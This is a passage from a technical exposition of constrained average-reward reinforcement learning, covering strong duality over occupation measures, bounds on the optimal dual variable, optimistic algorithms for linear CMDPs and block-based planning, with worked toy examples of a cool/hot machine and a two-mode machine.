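| Uniform mixing, possibly infinitely many states | $t_{\mathrm{mix}}$ as a contraction rate | Every step brings any two distributions closer | $t_{\mathrm{mix}}$ and a measure of how well all policies explore the features (Wei and colleagues) |
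| Unichain | $C_{\mathrm{hit}}$, $C_{\mathrm{tar}}$ | There is exactly one recurrent class | An upper bound on $C_{\mathrm{hit}}$ and the Slater margin $\delta$ (Satheesh and Aggarwal) |
| Finite diameter, no constraint | $D$ | Nothing | Only $S$ and $A$ (Jaksch and colleagues) |
| Bellman optimality equation, no constraint | $\mathrm{sp}(v^*)$ | Nothing | The span (Wei and colleagues) |
| Weakly communicating, with a constraint | Spans of the optimal policy's reward and utility biases | Nothing, but an optimal stationary policy with constant gains must exist | Both spans and $\delta$ (Yu and colleagues) |
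| Multichain | None | Nothing | No prior knowledge of these constants guarantees sublinear regret |

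## Occupation measures, strong duality and the dual variable

A primal-dual algorithm replaces the constraint with a term in the objective that weights utility by a multiplier $\lambda\ge0$. Let $D(\lambda)=\sup_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)$ be the supremum of the resulting Lagrangian over stationary policies, and let $J_r^*$ be the supremum of the reward gain under the constraint. For every $\lambda\ge0$, $D(\lambda)$ is at least $J_r^*$, because the Lagrangian of a policy that meets the constraint is at least its reward gain. Strong duality means that $D(\lambda^*)=J_r^*$ for some $\lambda^*\ge0$. If it fails, $D(\lambda)$ exceeds $J_r^*$ for every $\lambda\ge0$. Whether strong duality holds depends on how the states connect, and the reason is easiest to see when policies are described by how often they use each state-action pair.

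### A linear program over long-run frequencies

The gain is not a linear function of the policy. Suppose the operator of the cool/hot machine can run it fast or gently while it is cool. A fast step earns reward 1 and overheats the machine with probability 0.4, while a gentle step earns 0.5 and overheats it with probability 0.1. A hot machine earns nothing and cools with probability 0.4. The gain is 0.5 for always running fast and 0.4 for always running gently. Choosing between the two with a fair coin at each cool step gives 0.462 instead of the midpoint 0.45, because the policy also affects how often the machine is cool.

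The occupation measure of a policy $\pi$ that starts in state $s_1$ is the long-run fraction of time it spends in each state-action pair:

$$q(s,a)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\,\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T\mathbf 1\{s_t=s,\,a_t=a\}\,\Big|\,s_1\Big].$$

Both gains are linear in $q$, since $J_r^\pi=\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)q(s,a)$ and $J_g^\pi=\sum_{s,a}g(s,a)q(s,a)$. The entries of $q$ are nonnegative, sum to 1 and satisfy one flow constraint per state:

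$$\sum_a q(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,q(s',a')\qquad\text{for every } s.$$

The left side is the fraction of time in state $s$, and the right side is the rate of arrivals there. These conditions define a polytope $\mathcal Q$, a bounded region with flat faces. Maximizing the reward over it,

$$\max_{q\in\mathcal Q}\ \sum_{s,a}r(s,a)q(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{s,a}g(s,a)q(s,a)\ge b,$$

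is a linear program, because the objective and all the constraints are linear.

Let $x$, $y$ and $z$ be the fractions of time the machine is cool and running fast, cool and running gently, and hot. The flow constraint is $0.4x+0.1y=0.4z$. If the machine has to be cool at least 70 percent of the time, the solution is $x=0.167$, $y=0.533$ and $z=0.3$, with a reward gain of 0.433. The policy runs a cool machine fast with probability $x/(x+y)=0.238$.

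In general, the policy for $q$ is $\pi(a\mid s)=q(s,a)/\sum_{a'}q(s,a')$, with any action allowed in states of frequency zero. The flow constraints imply that the state frequencies in $q$ are a stationary distribution of the resulting chain, which means one step of the chain leaves them unchanged. In a unichain process, the chain has only one stationary distribution, and its long-run frequencies equal that distribution from every starting state. The policy therefore has occupation measure $q$, so every point in the polytope is achievable. Yu and colleagues credit this equivalence to Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*.

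Strong duality for unichain problems then follows from the standard duality theorem for linear programs. In the example, $D(\lambda)$ is the larger of $0.5-0.2\lambda$ (always fast) and $0.4+0.1\lambda$ (always gentle). Its minimum is 0.433, at $\lambda^*=1/3$, which matches the solution of the program. $\lambda^*$ is also the rate at which the best reward gain falls as the threshold rises, so raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.71 lowers the gain by about 0.0033.

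The program has one variable per state-action pair and requires the transition probabilities, so it is impractical for a scheduler with $10^{20}$ states. It matters for large problems because the proofs use it.

### Frequencies that no stationary policy reaches

In a weakly communicating process, stationary policies may not reach every point of the polytope. The two-mode machine with no optimal stationary policy is an example. Let $x$ be the fraction of steps on which the machine stays in mode 1, which equals its utility gain, and $y$ the fraction on which it stays in mode 2, which equals its reward gain. The flow constraints require equally many switches in each direction, so the polytope is the triangle $x\ge0$, $y\ge0$, $x+y\le1$.

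Suppose a stationary policy starts in mode 1 and leaves modes 1 and 2 with probabilities $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If both are positive,

$$x=\frac{\beta(1-\alpha)}{\alpha+\beta},\qquad y=\frac{\alpha(1-\beta)}{\alpha+\beta},$$

and $x+y$ is less than 1 because some time goes to switching. If $\alpha=0$, the machine never leaves mode 1 and the point is $(1,0)$. If $\beta=0$ but $\alpha>0$, it ends in mode 2 and the point is $(0,1)$. Stationary policies thus reach the whole triangle except for the open edge between these two corners. The achievable set is not convex, since it contains both corners but not their midpoint $(0.5,0.5)$. With the constraint $x\ge0.5$, that midpoint is the solution of the linear program.

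Yu and colleagues approach it with the policies $\alpha=\varepsilon$ and $\beta=\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, for which

$$x=\frac12,\qquad y=\frac12-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

At $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is the policy described earlier that earns about 0.490. It switches in 1.01 percent of its steps, and its utility bias has a span of $(1-2\varepsilon)/(2\varepsilon)=49$, about the same as the span of its reward bias.

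The example goes back to Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2005), *On the Empirical State-Action Frequencies in Markov Decision Processes Under General Policies*. They prove that in a finite weakly communicating process, for each point of the polytope, some policy that may change its behavior over time reaches that point from every starting state. For the missing midpoint, this is the policy of ever longer stays. The frequencies along the actual run converge to the target with probability 1, and the probability of a deviation of any fixed size falls exponentially with the number of steps. Yu and colleagues use this result to show that policies with memory cannot beat the supremum over stationary ones, so 0.5 is the right benchmark for a learning agent too.

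If a fair coin picks the starting mode and the machine then never switches, its expected frequencies are also at the midpoint, $(0.5,0.5)$. But Mannor and Tsitsiklis point out that the frequencies in an actual run do not converge to that point, since each run stays in one mode. Half of the runs earn no utility, although the expected utility meets the constraint.

### Why duality still holds under weak communication

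The supremum depends only on which values policies can approach, so it need not change if the achievable set is missing some of the polytope's edges. Yu and colleagues use this idea in a proof for finite weakly communicating problems. Every achievable measure satisfies the flow constraints, so the achievable set lies inside the polytope. They show that the achievable set also contains the polytope's interior and all its corners, which Mannor and Tsitsiklis had noted without a detailed proof.

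A measure $q$ in the interior gives positive frequency to every state-action pair that can have one. Weak communication guarantees that some policy links all the states that can recur into a single recurrent class. In those states, the policy formed from $q$ as before takes each of the linking policy's actions with positive probability, so it also has a single recurrent class. The unichain argument then applies, and the policy's occupation measure is $q$ from every starting state.

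For each corner, there is a reward function whose maximum over the polytope occurs only at that corner. In the unconstrained problem with that reward, the supremum over stationary policies equals the corner's value, because interior measures come arbitrarily close to the corner. A finite unconstrained problem always has an optimal deterministic policy. That policy's occupation measure attains the maximum, so it must be the corner.

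It remains to show that the constrained supremum over achievable measures equals the solution of the linear program. Let $q^\circ$ be a solution of this program, and suppose some interior measure $\bar q$ has utility above $b$. The mixture $\theta\bar q+(1-\theta)q^\circ$ lies in the interior for every $\theta$ between 0 and 1, so a stationary policy achieves it. The mixture also meets the constraint, and its reward approaches that of $q^\circ$ as $\theta$ goes to zero. In the two-mode machine, mixing 1 percent of the interior point $(0.6,0.2)$ into $(0.5,0.5)$ gives $(0.501,0.497)$, which is achievable and loses 0.003 in reward.

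If no interior measure has utility above $b$, no measure in the polytope does, so the measures that meet the constraint form a face of the polytope on which utility is exactly $b$. The best reward on this face occurs at one of its corners, which is also a corner of the polytope and therefore achievable.

Linear-programming duality now applies to the polytope. For each fixed price the inner problem has no constraint beyond the polytope itself, so its maximum occurs at a corner, which a stationary policy achieves. Writing $r\cdot q$ and $g\cdot q$ for the two gains, this gives

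$$J_r^*=\max_{q\in\mathcal Q,\;g\cdot q\ge b}r\cdot q=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\max_{q\in\mathcal Q}\big[r\cdot q+\lambda(g\cdot q-b)\big]=\min_{\lambda\ge0}D(\lambda).$$

In the two-mode machine, the Lagrangian value is $\lambda/2$ for staying in mode 1 and $1-\lambda/2$ for staying in mode 2. The maximum of these two values is minimized at $\lambda^*=1$, where it equals 0.5, the supremum that no stationary policy attains.

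The theorem requires only a feasible constraint and finitely many states and actions, so it covers the scheduler's $10^{20}$ states but not a continuous state space. Yu and colleagues list infinite spaces as an open problem because their argument uses finite-dimensional linear programs.

Duality does not supply an optimal policy, but the analysis of their learning algorithm needs one because the algorithm limits its value estimates to a range computed from that policy's bias spans. They therefore assume, as Ghosh and colleagues do, that an optimal stationary policy with constant gains exists. The two-mode machine satisfies strong duality but violates this assumption.

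### How large the price can get

The Slater condition limits $\lambda^*$. Since $D(\lambda^*)$ is the best priced value over all policies, it is at least the priced value of the policy $\bar\pi$ that has the margin $\delta$:

$$J_r^*=D(\lambda^*)\ge J_r^{\bar\pi}+\lambda^*\big(J_g^{\bar\pi}-b\big)\ge J_r^{\bar\pi}+\lambda^*\delta .$$

Rearranging, and using that both reward gains lie between 0 and 1,

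$$\lambda^*\le\frac{J_r^*-J_r^{\bar\pi}}{\delta}\le\frac1\delta .$$

For the scheduler with $\delta=0.1$, the optimal dual variable is at most 10. The middle expression can be much smaller than $1/\delta$. In the cool/hot example, always running gently has a margin of 0.1 and a reward gain only 0.033 below the optimum, so the middle expression is 1/3, which is the exact value of the optimal dual variable, while $1/\delta$ is 10. An algorithm has to use $1/\delta$ because it is given $\delta$ but neither of the two reward gains.

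During learning, the dual variable could rise far beyond $1/\delta$ after a long run of shortfalls. Algorithms prevent this by projecting it onto the interval $[0,2/\delta]$ after each update. A cap of $1/\delta$ would be enough to include the optimal dual variable, but the larger interval matters when the analysis has to bound constraint violation separately from regret.

### From one bound to two

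The analysis of a primal-dual algorithm first produces a single bound that combines both measures,

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Violation}(T)\le\Delta\qquad\text{for every }\lambda\in[0,2/\delta],$$

where $\Delta$ collects the errors from estimation, from approximating the long-run problem and from moving the price. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives $\mathrm{Regret}(T)\le\Delta$. There is no equally direct way to bound the violation, because a very negative regret could offset a large violation and keep the sum below $\Delta$.

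Strong duality limits how negative the regret can get. Yu and colleagues consider the unconstrained problem with reward $r+\lambda^*(g-b)$. Its optimal gain is $D(\lambda^*)$, which equals $J_r^*$ by duality, and it has a bias function $v$ such that

$$J_r^*+v(s)\ge r(s,a)+\lambda^*\big(g(s,a)-b\big)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\qquad\text{for all } s,a.$$

They add this inequality over the states and actions of the actual run. The bias terms cancel from one step to the next, apart from the two ends of the run and the random difference between the expected and the actual next state. With probability at least $1-p$, the total of these leftovers is at most

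$$E=\mathrm{sp}(v)\big(1+\sqrt{2T\ln(1/p)}\big),$$

and therefore

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)\ge-\lambda^*\,\mathrm{Violation}(T)-E .$$

This holds for any agent, however it chooses its actions. Apart from $E$, violating the constraint by one unit of utility can add at most $\lambda^*$ units of reward beyond the benchmark.

Setting $\lambda=2/\delta$ in the combined bound and inserting this inequality gives $(2/\delta-\lambda^*)\,\mathrm{Violation}(T)\le\Delta+E$. Since $\lambda^*\le1/\delta$, the factor on the left is at least $1/\delta$, so a positive violation satisfies

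$$\mathrm{Violation}(T)\le\delta\,(\Delta+E).$$

Suppose the two-mode machine stays in mode 2 for a million steps. Its regret is −500,000 and its violation is 500,000. At $\lambda=\lambda^*=1$, regret plus $\lambda$ times violation is zero, so a bound on this sum only for $\lambda$ up to 1 would not rule out this behavior. Staying in mode 1 has a margin of $\delta=0.5$, so the cap on $\lambda$ is $2/\delta=4$. At $\lambda=4$ the sum is 1.5 million, which a bound of $\Delta=10{,}000$ rules out. For this machine, $v=0$ in both modes solves the inequality, so $E=0$ and the violation is at most 5,000. The span of $v$, which enters $E$, is zero even though the nearly optimal stationary policies have spans of 49 or more, because $v$ belongs to a problem without a constraint.

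A higher cap would increase both the factor on the left and $\Delta$, because the dual variable would have a wider range. With the cap at $2/\delta$, the leading term of Yu and colleagues' regret bound grows like $1/\delta$ as the margin shrinks, but the leading term of their violation bound does not. A barely feasible constraint therefore mainly weakens the guarantee on reward. The earlier analysis by Ghosh and colleagues, which gives a weaker rate for their efficient algorithm, relied on strong duality for finite-horizon problems instead.

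### Restricted policy classes

Yu and colleagues cite *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain et al., 2019) for the central role of duality in CMDP algorithms. A zero duality gap over all policies does not imply a zero gap over a parameterized class, because the class may not contain a suitable mixture or anything close to one.

For example, suppose the operator of the two-mode machine can choose only one number $\theta$, and at every step the machine moves to mode 2 with probability $\theta$ and to mode 1 otherwise, regardless of its current mode. The utility gain is then $(1-\theta)^2$ and the reward gain is $\theta^2$. The constraint requires $\theta\le0.293$, so the best reward gain in the class is 0.086. For every $\lambda\ge0$, the Lagrangian $\theta^2+\lambda\big((1-\theta)^2-0.5\big)$ is largest at $\theta=0$ or $\theta=1$, and the minimum of $D(\lambda)$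 is still 0.5. The duality gap is therefore 0.414. Rare random failures of the switch would make the machine ergodic and hardly change these numbers, so poor connectivity does not cause the gap.

A primal-dual algorithm on this class would alternate between stretches near $\theta=0$ and stretches near $\theta=1$ as the dual variable moved above and below 1. If the stretches were long, both averages over the whole run could approach 0.5, but the policy in use at any moment would earn almost no reward or almost no utility.

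Yu and colleagues credit Bai and colleagues with establishing strong duality for general parameterization in ergodic problems, but Bai and colleagues write that it does not hold there. The example supports Bai and colleagues. They assume that the policy class contains a Slater policy, bound the optimal dual variable of the parameterized problem, and project the dual variable onto $[0,2/\delta]$ during learning. They first prove that the Lagrangian converges at an average rate of $T^{-1/5}$, and then need additional lemmas to obtain separate rates for reward and constraint. Smaller updates to the dual variable lower the regret but increase the constraint violation.

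### Multichain problems

The proof for weakly communicating problems fails when no policy can link the recurring states. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give the example of two disconnected states with no actions to choose from. The flow constraints allow any division of time between the two, but a run that starts in one state never visits the other. Yu and colleagues say it is unclear whether strong duality holds over stationary policies for multichain problems.

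Strong duality can fail over stationary policies, as in a one-way version of the two-mode machine. The machine starts in mode 1, where staying earns utility 1, and can move to mode 2, where it earns reward 1 forever and cannot return. A stationary policy with any positive probability of leaving ends in mode 2 and has a utility gain of 0. With the threshold at 0.5, the only feasible stationary policy never leaves and earns no reward. The Lagrangian values of staying and leaving are again $\lambda/2$ and $1-\lambda/2$, so the dual optimum is 0.5, while the constrained optimum over stationary policies is 0.

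A policy with memory can close this gap in expectation by tossing a fair coin once and then either staying forever or leaving. *Achieving Target State-Action Frequencies in Multichain Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* gives a general construction that follows one stationary policy and switches to another at a random time. In the one-way machine, however, the coin toss leaves half of the runs earning utility 0 forever. No policy can reach 0.5 for both averages within a single run, because the machine cannot return after leaving.

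The coin toss also conflicts with Bellman's principle of optimality, under which the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from the state the agent has reached. If the result of the toss is to stay, the agent remains in mode 1 with a plan that earns no reward, even though solving the same problem again from mode 1 would require another toss. *On constrained Markov decision processes (1996)* reports that in multichain problems with constraints on expected frequencies, even a unique optimal policy may violate the principle. Constraints on the frequencies along each individual run avoid this problem.

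## Optimism through the average-reward Bellman equation

An agent can also enforce the constraint without a dual variable. The first of three algorithms by Ghosh and colleagues estimates the reward and utility gains of candidate policies and rules out any policy whose estimated utility gain is below $b$. It needs neither strong duality nor a Slater margin, and it reaches the $\sqrt T$ rate for linear CMDPs. It extends FOPO (Fixed-point OPtimization with Optimism), an algorithm by Wei and colleagues for unconstrained problems with linear function approximation.

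### A regression whose targets contain the answer

Suppose the first coordinate of every feature vector is 1, and let $e_1=(1,0,\ldots,0)$. In a linear problem without a constraint, the Bellman equation for the optimal policy becomes

$$\phi(s,a)^\top w^*=r(s,a)-J^*+\mathbb E\big[v^*(s')\mid s,a\big],\qquad w^*=\theta_r-J^*e_1+\sum_{s'}v^*(s')\,\mu(s').$$

If the agent knew $J^*$ and $v^*$, it could find $w^*$ by ordinary regression. For each past step $\tau$, with features $\phi_\tau$ and reward $r_\tau$, it would compute the target $y_\tau=r_\tau-J^*+v^*(s_{\tau+1})$, whose expected value is $\phi_\tau^\top w^*$. Least squares with a small penalty on long weight vectors then gives

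$$w=\Lambda_t^{-1}\sum_{\tau<t}\phi_\tau\,y_\tau,\qquad \Lambda_t=I+\sum_{\tau<t}\phi_\tau\phi_\tau^\top .$$

But the agent knows neither quantity, and $v^*(s)=\max_a\phi(s,a)^\top w^*$ depends on the very weights that the regression should produce. Without a last step to work backward from, Wei and colleagues put the same unknown $w$ on both sides, which makes a fixed-point equation, and treat the gain as another unknown. FOPO looks for the solution with the highest gain:

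$$\begin{aligned}\max_{w,\,\varepsilon,\,J}\ J\quad\text{subject to}\quad & w=\Lambda_t^{-1}\sum_{\tau<t}\phi_\tau\big(r_\tau-J+v_w(s_{\tau+1})\big)+\varepsilon,\\ & v_w(s)=\max_a\phi(s,a)^\top w,\quad \|\varepsilon\|_{\Lambda_t}\le\beta,\quad \|w\|\le(2+\mathrm{sp}(v^*))\sqrt d .\end{aligned}$$

The agent then takes the action with the highest $\phi(s,a)^\top w$.

The slack vector $\varepsilon$ allows for sampling error. Its squared norm is

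$$\|\varepsilon\|_{\Lambda_t}^2=\|\varepsilon\|^2+\sum_{\tau<t}(\phi_\tau^\top\varepsilon)^2,$$

so the limit $\beta$ mainly restricts how far the slack can shift predictions for state-action pairs the agent has already tried. Predictions for rarely seen features can shift much further. Maximizing $J$ therefore favors policies that might do well in little-known parts of the problem. This is the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty: the agent either earns the high gain it hoped for or collects data that lower the estimate.

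The constant feature shows how much optimism the program allows. Raising $J$ by $c$ lowers every target by $c$, and a slack of $c\,e_1$ raises every prediction by $c$, so these cancel except for a small effect of the penalty. This slack has a norm of about $c\sqrt t$, so after $t$ steps the program can overstate the gain by about $\beta/\sqrt t$, which adds up to about $2\beta\sqrt T$ over the run.

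### Adding the utility and the policy

With a constraint, the agent has to estimate two gains and two bias functions for the same policy. Since the greedy policy may be infeasible, Ghosh and colleagues make the policy a variable of the program. They write one fixed-point equation for the reward and one for the utility, using $f$ for either $r$ or $g$:

$$\begin{aligned}\max\ J_r\quad\text{subject to}\quad & w_f=\Lambda_t^{-1}\sum_{\tau<t}\phi_\tau\big(f_\tau-J_f+v_f(s_{\tau+1})\big)+\varepsilon_f\quad\text{for } f=r,g,\\ & v_f(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\phi(s,a)^\top w_f,\qquad J_g\ge b,\qquad \pi\in\Pi,\\ & \|\varepsilon_f\|_{\Lambda_t}\le\beta_f,\qquad \|w_f\|\le(2+\mathrm{sp}(v_f^*))\sqrt d .\end{aligned}$$

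The maximum is over both gains, both weight vectors, both slacks and the policy. (The published pseudocode places the slack inside the sum and measures it in a different norm, but the proof uses the form above.)

The program is optimistic about the constraint as well as the reward, so it can accept an infeasible policy while data are scarce. In the machine example, the machine must be cool at least 70 percent of the time. Always running it fast keeps it cool only half the time but earns 0.5 per step, more than the feasible optimum of 0.433. With $T=1{,}000{,}000$, a failure probability of 1 percent and a moderate policy class, Ghosh and colleagues' formula gives $\beta_g\approx116$. If the agent runs the machine fast almost every time, the program can keep accepting this policy until $116/\sqrt t$ falls below the policy's shortfall of 0.2. That takes about 340,000 steps, and by then the violation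 is about 67,000.

### Why the true optimum satisfies the program

The optimal policy $\pi^*$, with its true gains and weights, also has to pass the test, or the program might discard it. Substituting the Bellman equation into the regression shows which slack the truth needs:

$$\varepsilon_f^*=\Lambda_t^{-1}w_f^*+\Lambda_t^{-1}\sum_{\tau<t}\phi_\tau\Big(\mathbb E\big[v_f^*(s')\mid s_\tau,a_\tau\big]-v_f^*(s_{\tau+1})\Big).$$

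The first term corrects for the penalty, and its norm is at most $\|w_f^*\|$. The second is sampling noise. Given the past, each difference in parentheses has mean zero and is at most $\mathrm{sp}(v_f^*)$ in size. A standard concentration inequality bounds the norm of the sum by order $\mathrm{sp}(v_f^*)\sqrt{d\log T}$ with high probability.

The sum of the two terms is at most $\beta_f$, which is of order $d\,(2+\mathrm{sp}(v_f^*))$ up to logarithms. The other requirements also hold, since $J_g^*\ge b$ by definition and Ghosh and colleagues assume $\pi^*\in\Pi$. The program therefore maximizes over a set that contains the true solution, so its estimated reward gain is at least $J_r^*$. Its estimated utility gain is always at least $b$, though it may be below $J_g^*$.

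### Why the policy has to be smooth

The concentration inequality above holds for a function fixed in advance, such as $v_f^*$, but not necessarily for the agent's estimate $v_f$, because the program chooses $v_f$ after seeing the data and may pick a function for which the noise happens to be favorable.

The usual remedy is a covering argument. We choose a finite list of functions such that every possible $v_f$ is within $1/T$ of one on the list, and apply the inequality to all of them at once. The error then grows with the square root of the logarithm of the list's length. In FOPO, a grid over the $d$ weights suffices because a small change in $w$ changes $\max_a\phi(s,a)^\top w$ only slightly. The logarithm of the grid's size is of order $d\log T$.

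This argument fails for greedy policies when there are two value functions. In the earlier single-state machine, the fast setting earns reward 1 and utility 0, and the gentle setting earns reward 0 and utility 1. If the policy maximizes $r+\lambda g$, raising $\lambda$ from 0.999 to 1.001 increases the maximum by only 0.001 but switches the policy from fast to gentle, so its reward drops from 1 to 0 and its utility rises from 0 to 1. These changes nearly cancel in the combined value, but the constraint $J_g\ge b$ requires a separate estimate of utility, and nearby weights no longer imply nearby utility values. Allowing arbitrary policies doesn't help, because the list would then need extra coordinates for every state.

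Ghosh and colleagues therefore restrict the search to softmax policies,

$$\Pi=\Big\{\pi_\zeta:\ \pi_\zeta(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\phi(s,a)^\top\zeta}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\phi(s,a')^\top\zeta}},\quad \zeta\in\mathbb R^d,\ \|\zeta\|\le L\Big\}.$$

The probabilities change gradually with the parameters. If $\|\zeta-\zeta'\|\le1/2$, then in every state

$$\sum_a\big|\pi_\zeta(a\mid s)-\pi_{\zeta'}(a\mid s)\big|\le8\,\|\zeta-\zeta'\| .$$

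A grid over $w_f$ and $\zeta$ now covers all possible $v_f$. It has $2d$ coordinates instead of $d$, so the logarithm of its size is still of order $d\log T$ and depends on $L$ only logarithmically. The proof works for any other parameterized class with a similar smoothness property.

### From optimistic gains to the two bounds

Once the noise is under control, the program's solution almost satisfies a Bellman equation of its own. Writing $q_f(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top w_f$,

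$$J_f+q_f(s,a)=f(s,a)+\mathbb E\big[v_f(s')\mid s,a\big]+\text{error},$$

where the error is at most of order $\beta_f\,\|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Lambda_t^{-1}}$. The norm here is large for unfamiliar features and small for familiar ones.

Summing this equation over the steps of the actual run shows that the sum of $J_f-f(s_t,a_t)$ equals the sum of $\mathbb E[v_f(s_{t+1})]-q_f(s_t,a_t)$ plus the errors. Since the agent draws its action from $\pi$, $q_f(s_t,a_t)$ equals $v_f(s_t)$ on average. The bias terms of successive steps therefore cancel up to random noise, as long as the solution stays the same.

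A new solution can have a completely different $v_f$, which interrupts the cancellation. If the agent re-solved the program at every step, these jumps could add up to a loss proportional to $T$. It therefore re-solves the program only when the determinant of $\Lambda_t$ has doubled since the last time. With one feature per state-action pair, this determinant is the product of one plus the number of visits over all pairs, so it doubles when one visit count roughly doubles or when many counts grow a little. The determinant starts at 1 and grows at most like $T^d$, so the agent re-solves the program only $O(d\log T)$ times. For $d=100$ and a million steps, this is about 2,000 times instead of a million. Earlier algorithms for simpler problems used such lazy updates only to save computation, but Wei and colleagues need them to prove the regret bound.

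The errors add up to order $\beta_f\sqrt{dT}$ up to logarithms, because the features become familiar as the agent visits them. Since $\beta_f$ is of order $d$ times the span, this gives $\mathrm{sp}(v_f^*)\sqrt{d^3T}$. The estimated reward gain is at least $J_r^*$ and the estimated utility gain is at least $b$, so the same calculation bounds both measures. With probability at least $1-5p$,

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{Regret}(T)&\le O\big(\mathrm{sp}(v_r^*)\log(T/p)\sqrt{d^3T}\big),\\ \mathrm{Violation}(T)&\le O\big(\mathrm{sp}(v_g^*)\log(T/p)\sqrt{d^3T}\big).\end{aligned}$$

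Each bound depends only on its own span, and neither grows as the Slater margin shrinks.

### What the bounds require

The agent needs both spans as inputs, because they set the limits on the slack and the weights. It also needs to solve the program, and nobody knows how to do this efficiently. The fixed-point equations multiply the unknown policy by the unknown weights, so the solutions do not form a convex set. A brute-force grid with ten values for each coordinate of $w_r$, $w_g$ and $\zeta$ would have $10^{300}$ points for $d=100$.

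Requiring the optimal policy to be a softmax policy is restrictive, because a softmax policy takes every action with positive probability and optimal policies in larger problems rarely do. The machine with the 70 percent constraint meets the requirement. Its operator has a choice only in the cool state, where a score difference of 1.16 gives the optimal probability of 0.238 for running fast.

In a unichain problem with $S$ states, the linear program over occupation measures has at most $S+1$ independent constraints, including the one on utility, so some optimal solution gives positive frequency to at most $S+1$ state-action pairs. If this solution is unique and visits every state, its policy randomizes in at most one state and takes a fixed action in all the others. No softmax policy matches it exactly if more than one action is available in any of those other states. A large $L$ allows a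 close approximation. For example, when two actions' scores differ by 14, the agent takes the lower-scored one about once in 1.2 million steps. However, Ghosh and colleagues' theorem has no term for the remaining gap.

### Whether √T is settled under weak communication

In the conclusion of their duality paper, Yu and colleagues write that achieving $\sqrt T$ regret and violation under weak communication remains an open problem in both the tabular and linear settings. This seems to contradict the bounds above, and it conflicts with their introduction, where they credit Chen and colleagues with an inefficient $\sqrt T$ algorithm for tabular problems. The statement makes sense only for efficient algorithms, meaning those whose number of operations grows polynomially. In their September 2026 state-augmentation paper, Yu and colleagues made this qualification explicit, listed the result of Ghosh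 and colleagues as inefficient, and settled the tabular case.

| Algorithm | Problems | Rate for regret and violation | Efficient? | Main further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues, optimistic program | Linear | $T^{1/2}$ | No | Optimal policy in the softmax class |
| Chen and colleagues, program with span constraints | Tabular | $T^{1/2}$ | No | Known spans |
| Yu and colleagues, duality paper | Linear, finitely many states | $T^{2/3}$ | Yes, but the work grows with the number of states | Known Slater margin |
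| Yu and colleagues, state augmentation | Tabular | $T^{1/2}$ | Yes | Known Slater margin, reward and utility functions |

An algorithm that is efficient in this sense can still be slow. The state-augmentation algorithm needs on the order of $S^2AT^{5/2}$ operations, which is $10^{20}$ for 100 states, 10 actions and a million steps. Neither algorithm marked as efficient is practical for the scheduler with $10^{20}$ states. Ghosh and colleagues' second algorithm evaluates only states the agent has encountered, but its rate is $T^{3/4}$.

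All four results also assume that an optimal stationary policy with constant gains exists. The two-mode machine has no such policy, although Ghosh and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both write that every finite weakly communicating problem has one. Weak communication alone is therefore not enough for any of the four guarantees, even with unlimited computing power.

The state-augmentation paper also mentions $\sqrt T$ bounds for algorithms that repeatedly sample a model from the posterior and plan as if it were true. These bounds are Bayesian, so they apply to regret and violation averaged over a prior distribution of problems and do not guarantee the rate for each individual problem.

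There is still no efficient $\sqrt T$ algorithm for linear problems. Optimal methods for unconstrained problems rely on value estimates that change little from one update to the next. Yu and colleagues explain in the duality paper that changes in the dual variable $\lambda$ undermine this stability, because they also change the combined reward $r+\lambda g$ and hence the values. The program of Ghosh and colleagues avoids this difficulty by having no dual variable, but it requires solving an optimization problem that nobody can solve efficiently.

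## Splitting one long run into artificial episodes

Average-reward planning has no last step, so efficient algorithms for weakly communicating problems cut the run of $T$ steps into $K=T/H$ blocks of $H$ steps and treat each block as an episode. Within a block, the agent plans backward from the final step as if nothing came after it. The environment does not reset between blocks, so each block starts in the state where the previous one ended.

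### The cost of a block boundary

Let $V_{r,h}^\pi(s)$ be the expected total reward from step $h$ of a block to its end, when the agent is in state $s$ at step $h$ and follows the policy $\pi$. If $\pi$ is stationary and has the same gain from every state, then

$$\big|V_{r,h}^\pi(s)-(H-h+1)\,J_r^\pi\big|\le\mathrm{sp}(v_r^\pi).$$

The proof uses the average-reward Bellman equation, by which the expected reward at step $j$ equals $J_r^\pi+\mathbb E[v_r^\pi(s_j)]-\mathbb E[v_r^\pi(s_{j+1})]$. When we add this over steps $h$ to $H$, the bias terms cancel except at the two ends:

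$$V_{r,h}^\pi(s)-(H-h+1)\,J_r^\pi=v_r^\pi(s)-\mathbb E_\pi\big[v_r^\pi(s_{H+1})\mid s_h=s\big].$$

The right side is the difference between one bias value and an average of bias values, so it is at most the span. The same argument works for the utility.

In every block, the optimal policy $\pi^*$ therefore has an expected reward of at least $HJ_r^*-\mathrm{sp}(v_r^*)$ from any starting state. An agent that matches this policy's expected reward in each block loses at most one span per block, or $(T/H)\,\mathrm{sp}(v_r^*)$ in total. With a span of 20 and a million steps, the loss is at most 200,000 for blocks of 100 steps and 20,000 for blocks of 1,000.

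Part of this loss comes from poor decisions near the end of a block. For example, suppose the operator of the machine with a fast and a gentle setting maximizes $r+\lambda g$ with $\lambda=1$, where $g=1$ when the machine is cool. A cool machine earns 2 per step when run fast and 1.5 when run gently, and a hot machine earns nothing. Always running it gently averages 1.2 per step in the long run, compared with 1.0 for always running it fast. However, the plan for each block is to run the machine gently until the last step and then run it fast if it is cool, because overheating can no longer reduce the reward within the block. Running it fast adds 0.5 immediately but raises the probability of starting the next block hot by 0.3. A hot start is worth 3 less than a cool one, so the decision loses 0.4 overall.

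The lemma requires an optimal stationary policy with constant gains, which the two-mode machine from the earlier sections does not have. Planning in blocks could still work well there, because the plan for a block can change over time. If the agent switches modes once, halfway through each block, it wastes only one step per block. With $H=100$, its average reward and utility are both about 0.495. The existing proofs do not cover this case because they compare the agent with a stationary policy that has a finite span.

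### Tabular problems

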